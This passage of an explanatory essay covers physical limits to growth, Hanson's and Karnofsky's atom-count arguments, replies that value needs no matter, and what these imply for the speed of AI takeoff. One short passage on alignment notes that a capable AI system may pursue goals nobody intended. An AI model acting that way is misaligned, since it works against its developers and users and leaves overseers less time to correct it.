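# Physical limits to growth and what they imply for AI takeoff

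## Growth curves and what a ceiling does to them

Physical limits to growth are the bounds that finite matter, energy and computing capacity place on any quantity that keeps increasing. They matter to forecasts about artificial intelligence because many forecasters think AI could make the economy, or AI research itself, grow far faster than it does now, and fast growth reaches a limit sooner than slow growth. *This Can't Go On*, an essay by Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, argues that even today's growth of a few percent a year cannot last another ten thousand years, and that people should be ready for stagnation, explosive growth or collapse. How much follows from such an argument depends partly on physics and partly on the shapes that growth can take, which need only a little algebra to describe.

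### Doubling times and factors of ten

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a given time, usually a year. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at its current rate. For small rates, the doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the annual percentage, so a quantity growing at 2% doubles in about 35 years and one growing at 7% in about ten. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), a study of economic growth since 10,000 BCE, reports that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, a growth rate of about 3.7% a year.

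An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings. A quantity growing at 2% a year takes n years to grow tenfold, where 1.02^n = 10. Taking logarithms gives n = ln 10 / ln 1.02 = 2.303 / 0.0198, which is about 116 years. A hundredfold increase takes 233 years and a thousandfold increase 349.

If a quantity keeps growing by the same percentage each year, a very large error in estimating its ceiling, the largest value it can reach, leads to a fairly small error in estimating when it will get there. For example, if the estimated ceiling is a thousand times too low, a quantity growing at 2% a year will reach the true ceiling 349 years later than predicted, while one that doubles every year will reach it ten years later.

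### Three curves

*Doomsday*, a 1960 paper on human population by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, works through all three of the growth curves that matter here. In the equations, x is the size of the growing quantity and dx/dt is the amount it gains per unit of time.

**Exponential growth** follows dx/dt = rx. The gain is proportional to the size, so the percentage rate r and the doubling time stay constant. The solution is x = x₀e^(rt), where x₀ is the starting size. A population grows this way under conditions that the 1960 paper compares to paradise, with unlimited food, no hazards, and no individual getting in another's way.

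**Logistic growth** follows the equation dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K), where x is the population, r is its growth rate when x is tiny, and K is the ceiling. While x is tiny, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is practically exponential. As x rises, individuals compete for food or space, which the equation represents by shrinking the bracket. The percentage growth rate falls to half of r when x is half of K, and to a tenth of r when x is 90% of K. Absolute growth is fastest at the inflection point, where x is half of K. After that, gains get smaller and the curve levels off. Biologists had found reasonable fits to this S-shape in fruit flies living in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes.

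**Hyperbolic growth** follows dx/dt = ax^(1+k), with k above zero. Its percentage growth rate is ax^k, which rises as x rises. With k = 1, doubling x also doubles the percentage rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never adds up to more than 1. In the formula, x therefore reaches infinity after 1/(kg) years, where g is the present growth rate. At 2% growth, that is 50 years if k = 1 and 100 years if k = 1/2. As k approaches zero, the time grows without limit and the curve approaches an exponential.

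Von Foerster and colleagues expected k to be positive in humans because people communicate and form coalitions, whereas flies in a bottle only compete. A larger human population may therefore be better at fending off hazards and improving its living conditions.

Each curve in the table starts at 1 with a growth rate of about 2% a year. The hyperbola has k = 1 and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

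| Years from start | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 49 | 2.7 | 50 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 2.7 | infinite | 2.7 |
| 100 | 7.4 | – | 6.9 |
| 200 | 55 | – | 36 |
| 300 | 403 | – | 80 |
| 500 | 22,026 | – | 99.6 |

After a century the exponential and logistic columns differ by only 6%, which suggests that a distant ceiling is hard to infer from early data.

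### The hyperbola that missed

Human population is the best-known test of the hyperbolic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues fitted it to 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. The fitted exponent corresponds to a k of about 1.01, the typical error was around 7%, and the formula reached infinity late in 2026, give or take five and a half years. (The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.)

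The population growth behind the fit did accelerate. Lecture slides titled *Human Population* (2018) put the doubling time at 700 years, then 130, then 40, over roughly the last millennium. Shendruk (2026) calculated in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that under the 1960 formula, the doubling time would have kept shrinking, from about 30 years in 1960 to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. The formula gives more than 200 billion people at the start of 2026. The actual population that October was about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

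The fit held up for about three decades after publication. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it began to falter around 1993, while the break is nearer 1999 in the lecture slides. Roodman notes that the growth rate had peaked earlier, at 2.1% a year in 1968, and has since halved. Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children." This is a fair criticism of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, which ends by proposing families of just over two children, though von Foerster and his coauthors expected this to need deliberate control and to be extraordinarily difficult. Population growth slowed for a reason that had little to do with the size of the planet, so a growing quantity can level off far below any ceiling set by physics.

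Economic growth has slowed less than population growth, and Roodman describes a mechanism that could make it accelerate. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, it reinvests enough to add one unit of each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills is like building a second copy of the economy, so output doubles. Doubling technology, the know-how for turning inputs into output, doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input goes from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. Another round would bring it to 1,764. If technology stayed at its first level while the other inputs grew in the same way, output would double each generation (1, 2, 4, 8), which is exponential growth. The acceleration comes from investment in ideas, which everyone can use at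 once.

Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the model stops being accurate before that date, because some factor it leaves out begins to matter. Two such factors are delay and a ceiling. New techniques take time to spread, and with any fixed delay between steps, the numbers get very large without becoming infinite.

### Adding a ceiling

The simplest way to put a ceiling on a hyperbola is to multiply its rate of growth by the same bracket that limits the exponential: dx/dt = ax^(1+k)(1 − x/K). Growth speeds up for most of the rise and slows only near the top. With the table's numbers (k = 1, a ceiling of 100, a 2% start), this curve takes about 46 years to get from 1 to 10, then under seven years to get from 10 to 90. The logistic curve takes 220 years to get from 10 to 90. Both are S-curves that end at the same plateau, but for someone in the first few decades they imply very different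 futures. People usually have the steep curve in mind when they talk about an explosion that stops at physical limits.

A ceiling can be expressed as the number of doublings left before growth reaches it. A limit ten orders of magnitude above the present leaves room for 33 doublings, however fast they happen. They would take about 1,160 years at 2% annual growth, or 33 years at one doubling a year. Karnofsky does the same calculation with a far higher ceiling and finds that an economy doubling every year could continue at that rate for at most about 250 years.

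Growth that reaches a limit may end in a crash rather than a plateau. The logistic equation assumes that growth slows smoothly as the growing quantity nears its ceiling, K, and that K stays constant. Roodman also ran a version of the growth model in which the economy uses up natural resources faster than sunlight renews them. Output exploded, resources plunged, and then output fell too. Roodman treats this more as a sign of instability than as a forecast, since the model doesn't let people react, such as by switching energy sources.

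### What is growing

All of this applies to any x, but people arguing about limits often switch from one x to another. Economists mostly mean real GDP, the market value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Karnofsky's 2% is a growth rate for real GDP. Physical output is measured in quantities such as tonnes of steel or number of robots. Energy use is measured in joules. AI researchers measure computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are basic steps of computer arithmetic. They also use effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. AI capability, meaning what the systems can do, has no natural unit, so "ten times as capable" means little without a specified test.

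These quantities can grow at different rates. If engineers build chips that do twice as many operations per joule, computation doubles while energy use stays flat. If programmers then find a method that needs half the operations, effective compute doubles again on the same hardware. Value can also grow faster than the use of energy and materials, which economists call decoupling. Roodman quotes the economist Paul Romer's example of iron oxide. A century before manufacturers put it on plastic tape to make video recordings, its only visual use was as a pigment. The raw material was the same, but the instructions for using it had improved.

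A ceiling on one quantity limits another only if each unit of the second requires some minimum amount of the first, such as a minimum number of joules per operation or atoms per unit of economic value. We know a good deal from physics about the minimum for computation, but it's much less clear that one exists for economic value, and a good part of the dispute about long-run growth is about whether it does.

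### Takeoff, explosions and alignment

AI takeoff is the transition from AI with roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, along with the effects on the economy. *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, calls a takeoff "soft" if it takes years or decades and "hard" if it is faster.

Researchers have defined "fast" takeoff using different quantities. Tom Davidson, in work for Open Philanthropy, measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020) and AI that could readily automate all of them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, uses world output, and calls takeoff slow if output completes a doubling within four years, which takes growth of about 19% a year, before it first doubles within one year. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* adds a third possibility, "no takeoff",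 in which growth never gets very high, with 30% a year as a rough threshold. If AI learns to do most office work long before factories and power plants catch up, takeoff could be fast by Davidson's measure before growth in world output has risen much.

An intelligence explosion is fast and accelerating AI progress driven by AI that improves AI. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a version in which digital researchers find better algorithms, which let the same computers run more digital researchers, and the loop repeats until it nears some other limit. The article cites Davidson's March 2025 estimate that such a loop would most likely compress three years of AI progress, and possibly ten, into one year.

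The physical counterpart is an industrial explosion, in which production grows fast once machines build more machines without human labour. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses data on US industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A very capable system can still be badly aligned if it pursues goals that nobody meant it to have. The speed of takeoff affects how long people have to notice and fix such faults before the systems become much more powerful.

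A limit on growth doesn't imply that a steep S-curve is coming soon. The quantity in the table's logistic column has a firm ceiling and reaches it over five centuries, but its growth rate never rises above the initial 2%. Anyone who expects a steep climb also has to show that k is above zero for the economy or for AI research, and to expect it soon, they have to say when the acceleration starts.

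## The argument that present growth must end within ten thousand years

The best-known estimate of how many doublings the world economy has left comes from counting atoms. In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson wrote that growth couldn't continue at familiar rates for ten thousand more years, because people would eventually learn every useful way of arranging atoms and the speed of light would limit how quickly they could acquire more. His colleague Bryan Caplan objected that economics is about value rather than matter, so growth could go on forever inside simulated worlds (Econlib, 2009). Hanson replied with numbers, and Karnofsky published a version of them in 2021.

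### Two sums

In *Limits to growth*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson (2009) starts with about ten billion people and an economy that doubles every 15 years. At that rate, the economy would double about 10,000 / 15 = 667 times in ten thousand years. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.301 and 667 × 0.301 is about 200, the economy would then be about 10^200 times as big as today's.

Hanson estimates that there are about 10^57 atoms in the solar system and 10^70 in the galaxy, which has most of the mass within a million light-years. If the economy grew to 10^200 times its present size, each atom in the galaxy would have to support 10^130 economies the size of today's. At ten billion people per economy, that is 10^140 people per atom at today's standard of living, or one person per atom living 10^140 times better. Hanson thought it physically impossible to fit that many lives worth living into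 an atom, and he couldn't see creatures like us getting that much out of one life either.

Ten thousand years is a loose bound. If the economy doubled every 15 years, it would exceed one present-day world economy per atom after about 3,500 years.

Karnofsky uses a slower rate, 2% a year, and asks when the economy would outgrow the atoms. Since log₁₀ 1.02 is 0.0086, 8,200 years of growth give a power of 8,200 × 0.0086 = 70.5, or about 3 × 10^70. For the atoms, Karnofsky takes the highest mass for the Milky Way listed on Wikipedia, 4.5 × 10^12 times the mass of the Sun, and divides by the mass of a hydrogen atom:

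(4.5 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^30 kg) / (1.67 × 10^-27 kg) ≈ 5.4 × 10^69

Rounding the number of atoms up to 10^70 gives three present-day world economies for every atom in the galaxy. This overestimates the number of atoms, because it treats all of the galaxy's mass as hydrogen, the lightest atom, when much of that mass is dark matter, which isn't made of atoms.

The 2% growth rate is also a conservative assumption, because the world economy as a whole grows faster. Karnofsky chose it as a guess at growth in the richest countries, which aren't catching up with anyone else. US growth averaged 2.5% a year from 2000 to 2020 and 2.05% from 2015 to 2020. The International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At that rate, the economy would reach 10^70 times its present size in about 5,300 years instead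 of 8,100.

### Why a higher ceiling makes little difference

Nobody has derived a limit of one world economy per atom from physics. Hanson and Karnofsky use numbers like this because most people find them absurd. The real ceiling could be much lower or, conceivably, higher, but that would barely change the date by which present growth must end.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) gives the time to any limit as t = k/r, where r is the growth rate and k is roughly the natural logarithm of the ratio of the limit to the present level. The paper is about energy, but the formula also applies to atoms. At 2% growth, a tenfold increase takes 116 years, so if the ceiling were ten billion times higher than Karnofsky's, growth could continue for about another 1,160 years.

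The table gives the years until growth reaches various ceilings, each a multiple of the present world economy.

| Ceiling | 2% a year | Doubling every 15 years | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^57 (one economy per atom in the solar system) | 6,630 | 2,840 | 189 | 16 |
| 10^70 (one per atom in the galaxy) | 8,140 | 3,490 | 233 | 19 |
| 10^80 (ten billion per atom in the galaxy) | 9,300 | 3,990 | 266 | 22 |
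| 10^140 (10^70 per atom in the galaxy) | 16,280 | 6,980 | 465 | 39 |

The argument depends little on the galaxy's exact mass, which astronomers still dispute. *The Rotation Curve of the Milky Way* (Melchiorri and Ruchika, 2026) reviews the dispute, in which the lowest recent estimate is about 2 × 10^11 solar masses, roughly 1/22 of the figure Karnofsky used. If that estimate is right, 2% growth runs out of atoms about 160 years earlier.

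Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, considers an extravagant upper limit on economic output. Suppose that one second of bliss could be worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy could be a person who experiences a full year of such seconds. The total would be about 3 × 10^78 times today's output, and 2% annual growth would reach it in 9,150 years. Another 1,200 years of growth would make output 20 billion times larger still.

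Squaring the ceiling only doubles the time needed to reach it, as in the table's last row. Halving the growth rate also doubles that time, so the date depends far more on how fast the economy grows than on where the limit is.

### The speed of light

Other galaxies are too far away to supply more atoms within the 8,200 years. The nearest is 25,000 light-years away, according to *This Can Go On, Pt. 1: The Simmer Scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky. Most of the Milky Way's atoms are also out of reach. Melchiorri and Ruchika use a distance from the Sun to the galaxy's centre equivalent to about 26,700 light-years, and a ship travelling at the speed of light would cover less than a third of that in 8,200 years.

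Expansion at a fixed top speed also can't keep up with exponential growth for long. Suppose people spread out from Earth in every direction at the speed of light, through evenly scattered matter. After R years they'd have a sphere with a radius of R light-years and a volume proportional to R³. One more year would enlarge that volume by about 3/R, which is 2% after 150 years, 0.3% after a thousand years, and less than 0.04% after 8,200 years. Nachtrieb and Smith derive the same condition for a civilisation that needs ever more starlight.

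If the economy is still growing at 2% after 150 years of the fastest possible expansion, an increasing share of that growth has to come from getting more value out of each atom. Hanson therefore needs his claim about knowledge as well as the one about light, because if people could keep finding better arrangements of atoms forever, a shortage of new atoms wouldn't stop growth.

A much longer wait wouldn't change the sum by much. *A Map of the Universe* puts the number of stars that our radio signals will ever pass at about 2 × 10^21, because the expansion of the universe carries the most distant galaxies away too fast for any signal to catch them. This is about ten billion times the number of stars in the Milky Way. Everything that humanity could ever reach is therefore worth about 1,160 years of 2% growth, though getting to it would take billions of years. (The physicist Tom Murphy did a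 similar calculation for energy use, and as Karnofsky reads it, the limit arrives within 2,500 years.)

### Stagnation, explosion or collapse

Karnofsky concludes that the world should be ready for three possibilities, though he adds that something else might happen. In stagnation, growth slows or ends, and people divide up resources that no longer increase. In an explosion, growth accelerates until the economy doubles every year, month or even hour, and then runs into the limits. In a collapse, a catastrophe kills everyone or damages civilisation so badly that it never regains today's level of growth.

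An explosion would be short. Karnofsky limits yearly doubling to about 250 years because 2^250 is 1.8 × 10^75, more than 10,000 times the number of atoms in the galaxy. Monthly doubling could last at most about 20 years, since 240 doublings would multiply the economy by 1.8 × 10^72. Both limits are high, because nobody could collect the galaxy's atoms in 250 years, let alone 20. If only the solar system's atoms were available and each supported an economy the size of today's, yearly doubling would end after 189 years and monthly doubling after 16.

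Karnofsky also thinks this is likely to be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time. If growth at today's rate can last for at most another 82 centuries, not many more than 82 centuries can match this one's growth. There could be more if the economy repeatedly shrank and recovered, since each disaster that cut it to a tenth of its size would make room for another 116 years of 2% growth. If growth exploded this century, it could use up most of the possible doublings, leaving too few for any later century to grow as fast.

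*The Simmer Scenario* accepts that 2% growth can't last but proposes a fourth path, in which growth slows to between 0.2% and 0.5% a year for 25,000 years and then follows the cube of time as people spread to other galaxies. These rates fit under a ceiling of 10^70, which allows 0.65% a year over 25,000 years. If an economy like today's needs as many atoms as a human body (about 10^28), the ceiling still allows 0.39%. Even at 0.2% a year, the economy doubles every 350 years and ends up more than 10^21 times its present size, so this is stagnation only in the sense that growth slows. The essay uses this path to dispute that any one century has to be especially important, but it doesn't argue that slow growth is more likely than an explosion.

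### Why Karnofsky leans towards explosion

If there is a ceiling, the arithmetic limits how long the present rate can last. That limit is consistent with growth staying at 2% for eight thousand years and then stopping, starting to fade next year, or exploding. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes Hanson's calculation to support a forecast of near-zero growth rates. Karnofsky needs other evidence to favour an explosion over stagnation.

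Some of the evidence for this argument comes from history. Growth of a few percent a year is only a couple of hundred years old, and over the millennia before that, growth mostly sped up. If extended, Roodman's curve reaches infinity this century, which Karnofsky takes to mean that the economy would grow as fast as possible until it hit its limits. Scientific progress also appears concentrated in recent centuries. *Asimov's Chronology of Science and Discovery* starts in 4 million BC but devotes 553 of its 654 pages to the years after 1500. Karnofsky admits that reference books favour the recent past, so this is weak evidence.

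Karnofsky's other reason is technology that could copy human minds or do the same work, such as digital people (simulations of humans running on computers) or sufficiently advanced AI. For most of history, higher output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. An economy that could turn output directly into minds would restart that loop regardless of birth rates. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky says that automating or copying what people do to advance the economy could turn 100,000 years of progress into ten years, or one.

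The same technology makes steady growth all the way to the ceiling look odd. To get anywhere near 10^70 times today's output, people would probably need to understand in great detail what they value and how to arrange matter to produce as much of it as possible. Karnofsky expects anyone who knew this much to get close to the limit quickly, instead of growing 2% a year for thousands of years. Digital people might also do as much in one year as humans do in hundreds or thousands, and it would be a strange coincidence if their economy still grew at our pace.

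I find this the most persuasive part of the case, but it depends on someone building minds that can be copied. If nobody does, the argument from atoms is just as strong, but the case for an explosion loses its mechanism and rests only on the historical trend.

### "Call me in a few thousand years"

Karnofsky says a common reaction to the essay is to shrug and say "Call me in a few thousand years I guess?" In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, he gives two main reasons for caring now. The first is that far more people will probably live over the coming billions of years than over the next few generations, so if anything done today can affect them (reducing the risk of extinction, for example), it matters enormously. The second is that two centuries of fast growth feel normal because they cover several lifetimes, but they are very brief on the scale of human history. Someone who keeps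 this in mind may take strange futures more seriously.

Most of the point about timing still stands after this reply. At 2% a year, the economy will be about seven times its present size in a century, which uses up less than one of the 70 factors of ten in Karnofsky's calculation. The number of atoms in the galaxy doesn't make 2% growth in the 2050s any less likely.

The reply is stronger against people who treat steady growth as the default and ask for special evidence of anything else. Karnofsky says the calculation "was never meant to be a mathematical proof" that 2% growth is impossible, and asks what reason there is to expect a two-hundred-year-old trend to last another ten thousand years. That question is reasonable over ten thousand years, but the trend is by itself a fairly good reason to expect growth to continue for the next fifty. Anyone who expects it to break in that time has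 to identify what will cause the break.

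## The reply that value needs no matter

Hanson's and Karnofsky's calculations imply a limit to economic growth only if there is a limit to how much value people can get from each atom. Some economists doubt that there is one, or think it's too far off to matter. An economy can grow without using more material, because people can keep rearranging the same materials in ways they like better.

### The case for growth without a ceiling

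Caplan makes the case with virtual reality in a 2009 Econlib post. If people accept vivid virtual goods as substitutes for real ones, Caplan sees no reason growth of 1% or even 10% a year couldn't continue forever in simulations, with everyone ruling a utopia of their own. Computing power might be too scarce to simulate a big world in full detail, but Caplan doubts anyone would care whether it was accurate down to the microscopic level.

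Much ordinary growth already comes from rearranging resources. In Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth*, Romer compares the economy to a kitchen. If growth came only from more cooking, people would run out of ingredients, but history suggests it comes mainly from better recipes. As recently as 1995, most coffee shops needed a different lid for each cup size. A small change in the shape of the cups let one lid fit them all, which made coffee cheaper to serve.

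Romer also estimates how many recipes are left to try. Choosing four of about a hundred chemical elements and mixing them in whole-number proportions from 1 to 10 gives 330 billion mixtures, and laboratories testing a thousand a day would need nearly a million years to test them all. This counts each mixture 24 times, once for every order in which the four elements can be listed, so the corrected figures are about 13 billion mixtures and 37,000 years. Adding more elements, finer proportions, and different temperatures and pressures would make the number vastly larger.

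In Noahpinion's *The Metaverse and (near-)infinite economic growth*, the economist Noah Smith points out that a phone smashed with a hammer still contains all of its silicon and cobalt, so its value must have come from their arrangement. Smith also imagines a computer that simulates the whole Earth from the year 1600, particle by particle, with digital minds for its 554 million people. As they invent railways and cars, they produce and buy more and their lives improve, but the computer probably needs no more energy to simulate 1900 than 1600. Smith admits that nobody could build a simulation that big, but in principle GDP could rise inside it on a fixed supply of real resources.

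Some readers of Karnofsky's essay objected that the real limit is information, and that matter can hold far more bits than it has atoms. One of them used the Bekenstein bound, a physical limit on the information in a region of a given size and energy, to calculate a limit of about 4 × 10^106 bits for the galaxy. At 2% annual growth, an economy that started with a single bit would reach that limit in about 12,400 years. This ceiling is about 36 orders of magnitude higher than Karnofsky's, but growth would last only about 50% longer.

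Information isn't the same as value, so people might keep finding more valuable ways to arrange a fixed number of bits, though not forever. As far as physicists can tell, a fixed amount of matter and energy in a fixed space has only finitely many distinguishable states, and one of them must be the best. Smith accepts a version of this argument but thinks it doesn't matter for policy, because growth might continue for a very long time before anyone got near the best state.

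The number of untried recipes is a poor guide to how long that would be. If recipe values follow a bell curve, for example, the best of a thousand is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million only about 4.9. Growth could last much longer if extremely valuable recipes are more common than a bell curve implies, but nobody knows how common they are.

### How good life would have to be

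Hanson asks how much anyone could want what such growth would provide. In the 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, he describes someone with barely enough to live on who has two options. They can move up for certain to today's average standard of living, about 20 times higher, or they can roll 69 ten-sided dice. If every die shows 1, a 1 in 10^69 chance, they get a standard of living 10^140 times subsistence. Otherwise they stay where they are.

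The better choice depends on how much the person dislikes risk. Hanson assumes that utility, the benefit a person gets from income, rises with the square root of income, so four times the income is worth twice as much. If subsistence has a utility of 1, the options are worth:

Certain improvement: √20 ≈ 4.5

Dice: 10^-69 × √(10^140) + 1 = 10 + 1 = 11

This person should take the gamble. Even someone more cautious, whose utility rises with the fourth root of income, should accept odds of about 1 in 10^35. Hanson doubts that any experience could be good enough to make a human want such a gamble.

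The square root matters a lot. If utility could instead never exceed 1,000 times its subsistence level, nobody should accept odds much worse than 1 in 300, however large the prize. That would support Hanson's view that lives can't keep getting better at an exponential rate. It would also mean that income could grow 10^140-fold without making anyone willing to take the gamble.

Caplan replied with a universe containing one person and a machine that makes whatever this person imagines happen in virtual reality. He asked why we shouldn't call this person's standard of living infinitely higher than ours. Hanson answered with another choice, asking whether the person would give up half their income for an arbitrarily small chance of playing god, or for an arbitrarily short time doing it.

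In Overcoming Bias' *Limits of Imagination*, Hanson considers virtual worlds that improve by 4% a year, which makes them a billion times better every 529 years. Someone who valued a life by its length times its quality would then be indifferent between 310 years in one virtual world and ten seconds in its successor 529 years later. Hanson doesn't think people get billions of times more from the best stories than from fairly good ones. One commenter suggested that mathematics might never run out, because a slightly longer theorem can be far more interesting. Another called Hanson's case an argument from incredulity, which is fair, since the case is about human preferences and has little to do with physics. Hanson accepts that someone might be able to design creatures with the right preferences, but sees little reason to fill the universe with creatures so picky.

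Karnofsky grants the other side almost everything by imagining a galaxy in which every atom is a person having a "perfect year" of unbroken bliss, yet this postpones the end of 2% growth by only about a thousand years. (Karnofsky uses 3 × 10^8 seconds in a year, which is ten times too many. Correcting it brings the date forward by a little over a century.)

Karnofsky also imagines one experience worth 10^71 times today's world output. A risk-neutral person, who judges gambles only by their average payoff, would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance at it. If there were one person for every atom in the galaxy and they all took this gamble, there would be a roughly 90% chance that they would all die. Karnofsky admits that risk neutrality is a doubtful assumption and offers the gamble only to give a sense of scale.

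### Murphy's argument from energy prices

Tom Murphy argues in *Limits to economic growth*, a comment in *Nature Physics*, that growth would stop much sooner, probably within a century of energy and material use levelling off. He estimates that world output has been growing by about 3% a year, with roughly two percentage points coming from using more energy and one from producing more value per joule. Efficiency can't keep improving at this rate for long. Electric motors are already 80–90% efficient, and LEDs are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum for white light.

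Suppose physical resource use stops growing when it accounts for half of the economy, while GDP continues to grow at 2.3% a year, or tenfold per century. Nearly all growth then has to come from activities that need few resources, such as counselling or trading art. The physical part falls to 5% of GDP after one century, 0.5% after two, and eventually almost nothing. Food and energy become practically free, so one person could buy the whole supply and raise the price. Murphy thinks this is absurd. Because people can't do without these goods, their cost should settle at some minimum share of the economy, and then the rest of the economy can't grow either.

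How much GDP can still grow depends on how small the physical share of the economy can get. In one of Murphy's examples, the physical part never falls below a quarter of the economy, so GDP can double once, in about 30 years. *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist* (Resilience, 2012) is Murphy's account of a dinner at which he had this argument with an economics professor. In that conversation, energy starts at 10% of GDP and can't go below 1%, so GDP can grow tenfold, which takes a century.

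Smith objected on Noahpinion that air is also finite and essential, yet it's free and nobody has cornered the market. Anyone who tried would drive up the price as they bought and probably lose money when they sold. The comparison is imperfect because there's more air than anyone wants to breathe, whereas energy could still be scarce if its supply stopped growing. But the price of an essential good depends on what people would pay for a little more of it, and once everyone has enough energy for food and heating, that might not be much.

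Hanson's objection in Overcoming Bias' *Murphy on Growth Limits* is more damaging. He agrees that exponential growth must end but rejects Murphy's reason. Suppose utility is U = E^a × N^(1−a), where E is energy, N is everything else and a is a number between 0 and 1. In a competitive market, energy's share of income is then always a, however large N becomes. If a is 0.1 and N grows tenfold while E stays fixed, energy still takes 10% of income, and U rises by a factor of 10^0.9, or about 8. Energy costs ten times as much relative to other goods, but people are much better off. This example shows why rising energy prices don't necessarily mean inflation without real growth, as Murphy told the economist they would.

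Hanson's formula assumes that people can always make up for a lack of energy with more of other things. If they need the two in more rigid proportions, U approaches a ceiling set by E, and energy's share of income rises towards 100%. The formula also assumes that N keeps growing. If each unit of N needs some minimum number of joules, a fixed energy supply limits N regardless of prices. Even a virtual mansion needs a computer to run it, and Murphy mentions a supercomputer that uses about 5 megawatts, 50,000 times as much power as a person. A good argument for a ceiling therefore has to start from physical minimums or human preferences, since prices alone can't establish one.

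Murphy also expects some people to refuse to live in a simulation, which would stop energy use per person from falling towards zero. Smith and Hanson both reply that growth doesn't have to reach everyone. If a fixed fraction of people become exponentially better off, the average rises exponentially too.

Murphy eventually concedes that quality of life might improve for thousands of years on a fixed energy supply, though probably not by 2% a year. Smith says this is what economists mean by growth, but expects it to end too, once people learn to change their own desires and become completely satisfied.

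### How GDP can rise while output stays flat

Karnofsky's calculations assume "2% really real growth", meaning that each year people get 2% more of whatever makes output valuable. Real GDP growth may not mean this. Statisticians compare the output of neighbouring years at a common set of prices, then multiply the yearly growth rates together for longer periods. If people keep switching to new goods, GDP can rise indefinitely without any particular good becoming more plentiful.

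Horii (2023), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, gives a simple example. In every period, someone invents a medicine for a different infectious disease. It costs 2 when it's new and 1 in the next period. Manufacturers make one unit in each of these two periods and then stop, because the disease is gone. The economy always makes two units in total, but GDP grows:

| | Price this period | Units made last period | Units made this period |
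|---|---|---|---|
| New medicine | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Last period's medicine | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Medicine from two periods ago | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total value at this period's prices** | | **2** | **3** |

The total rises from 2 to 3, so statisticians record 50% growth, and the same in every later period. If a period lasts 20 years, this is about 2% a year. After 398 periods, or roughly 8,000 years, GDP would be 10^70 times its starting level. The economy would still be making two units of medicine, and people would have invented only about 400 new products, so the number of atoms in the galaxy doesn't rule out this growth.

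It's harder to say how much better off these people would be. Horii argues that GDP tends to understate the benefits of new goods. One way to measure them is to ask how much money someone in the past would have needed to live as well as people do now, and sometimes no amount would be enough. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, give the example of Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich but died of an infection in 1836. But in an extreme version of Horii's model, where people lose interest in goods as the goods get older, GDP grows steadily while utility doesn't rise.

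GDP can also grow more slowly because life has improved. Trammell and Jones describe an economy that makes only food, with output growing by 5% a year, until someone invents the string quartet. Productivity in music grows by only 1% a year. As people get closer to having all the food they want, they spend more of their income on music, and GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%. GDP is eventually far lower than it would have been without string quartets, although people are better off with them.

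A trickle of new products could therefore keep measured GDP growing by 2% a year for ten thousand years. This growth falls short of what Caplan wanted, because it doesn't require human lives to keep improving exponentially. Hanson's gamble is still a good reason to doubt that they could.

### Which quantity matters for AI takeoff

For AI takeoff, computation and physical output matter more than GDP. AI capability depends heavily on effective compute, and an industrial explosion requires more factories, robots and power plants. If people came to value virtual mansions a billion times more, none of these things would become easier to build. Caplan's simulated worlds would also have to run on physical computers, which take up space, use energy and give off heat.

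A takeoff might not even show up in GDP. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, constructs an economy in which the output of one good after another becomes infinite while GDP growth stays constant. By the time each good becomes unlimited, it's free, and people are spending their money on newer goods that are still scarce. Trammell also sees about a 1 in 3 chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or "the human touch", permanently holds back GDP before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold.

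A world like this might seem to have a slow takeoff, or none, under a definition based on world output, such as Christiano's, even while its machines multiplied very quickly. Trammell suggests tracking energy consumption to measure how fast people are using up the resources within their reach. Unlike GDP, energy consumption can't rise just because people have switched to new products, and it has a ceiling that doesn't depend on what anyone values.

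## The view that limits are close and growth will fade

Hanson's and Karnofsky's calculations put the end of present growth thousands of years away. Other writers think growth is already running into limits and will probably fade without AI ever causing an explosion. In his 2021 essay *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Magnus Vinding gives several reasons: growth has slowed, many machines can't get much more efficient, engineers can't keep shrinking transistors, and most economists don't expect an explosion.

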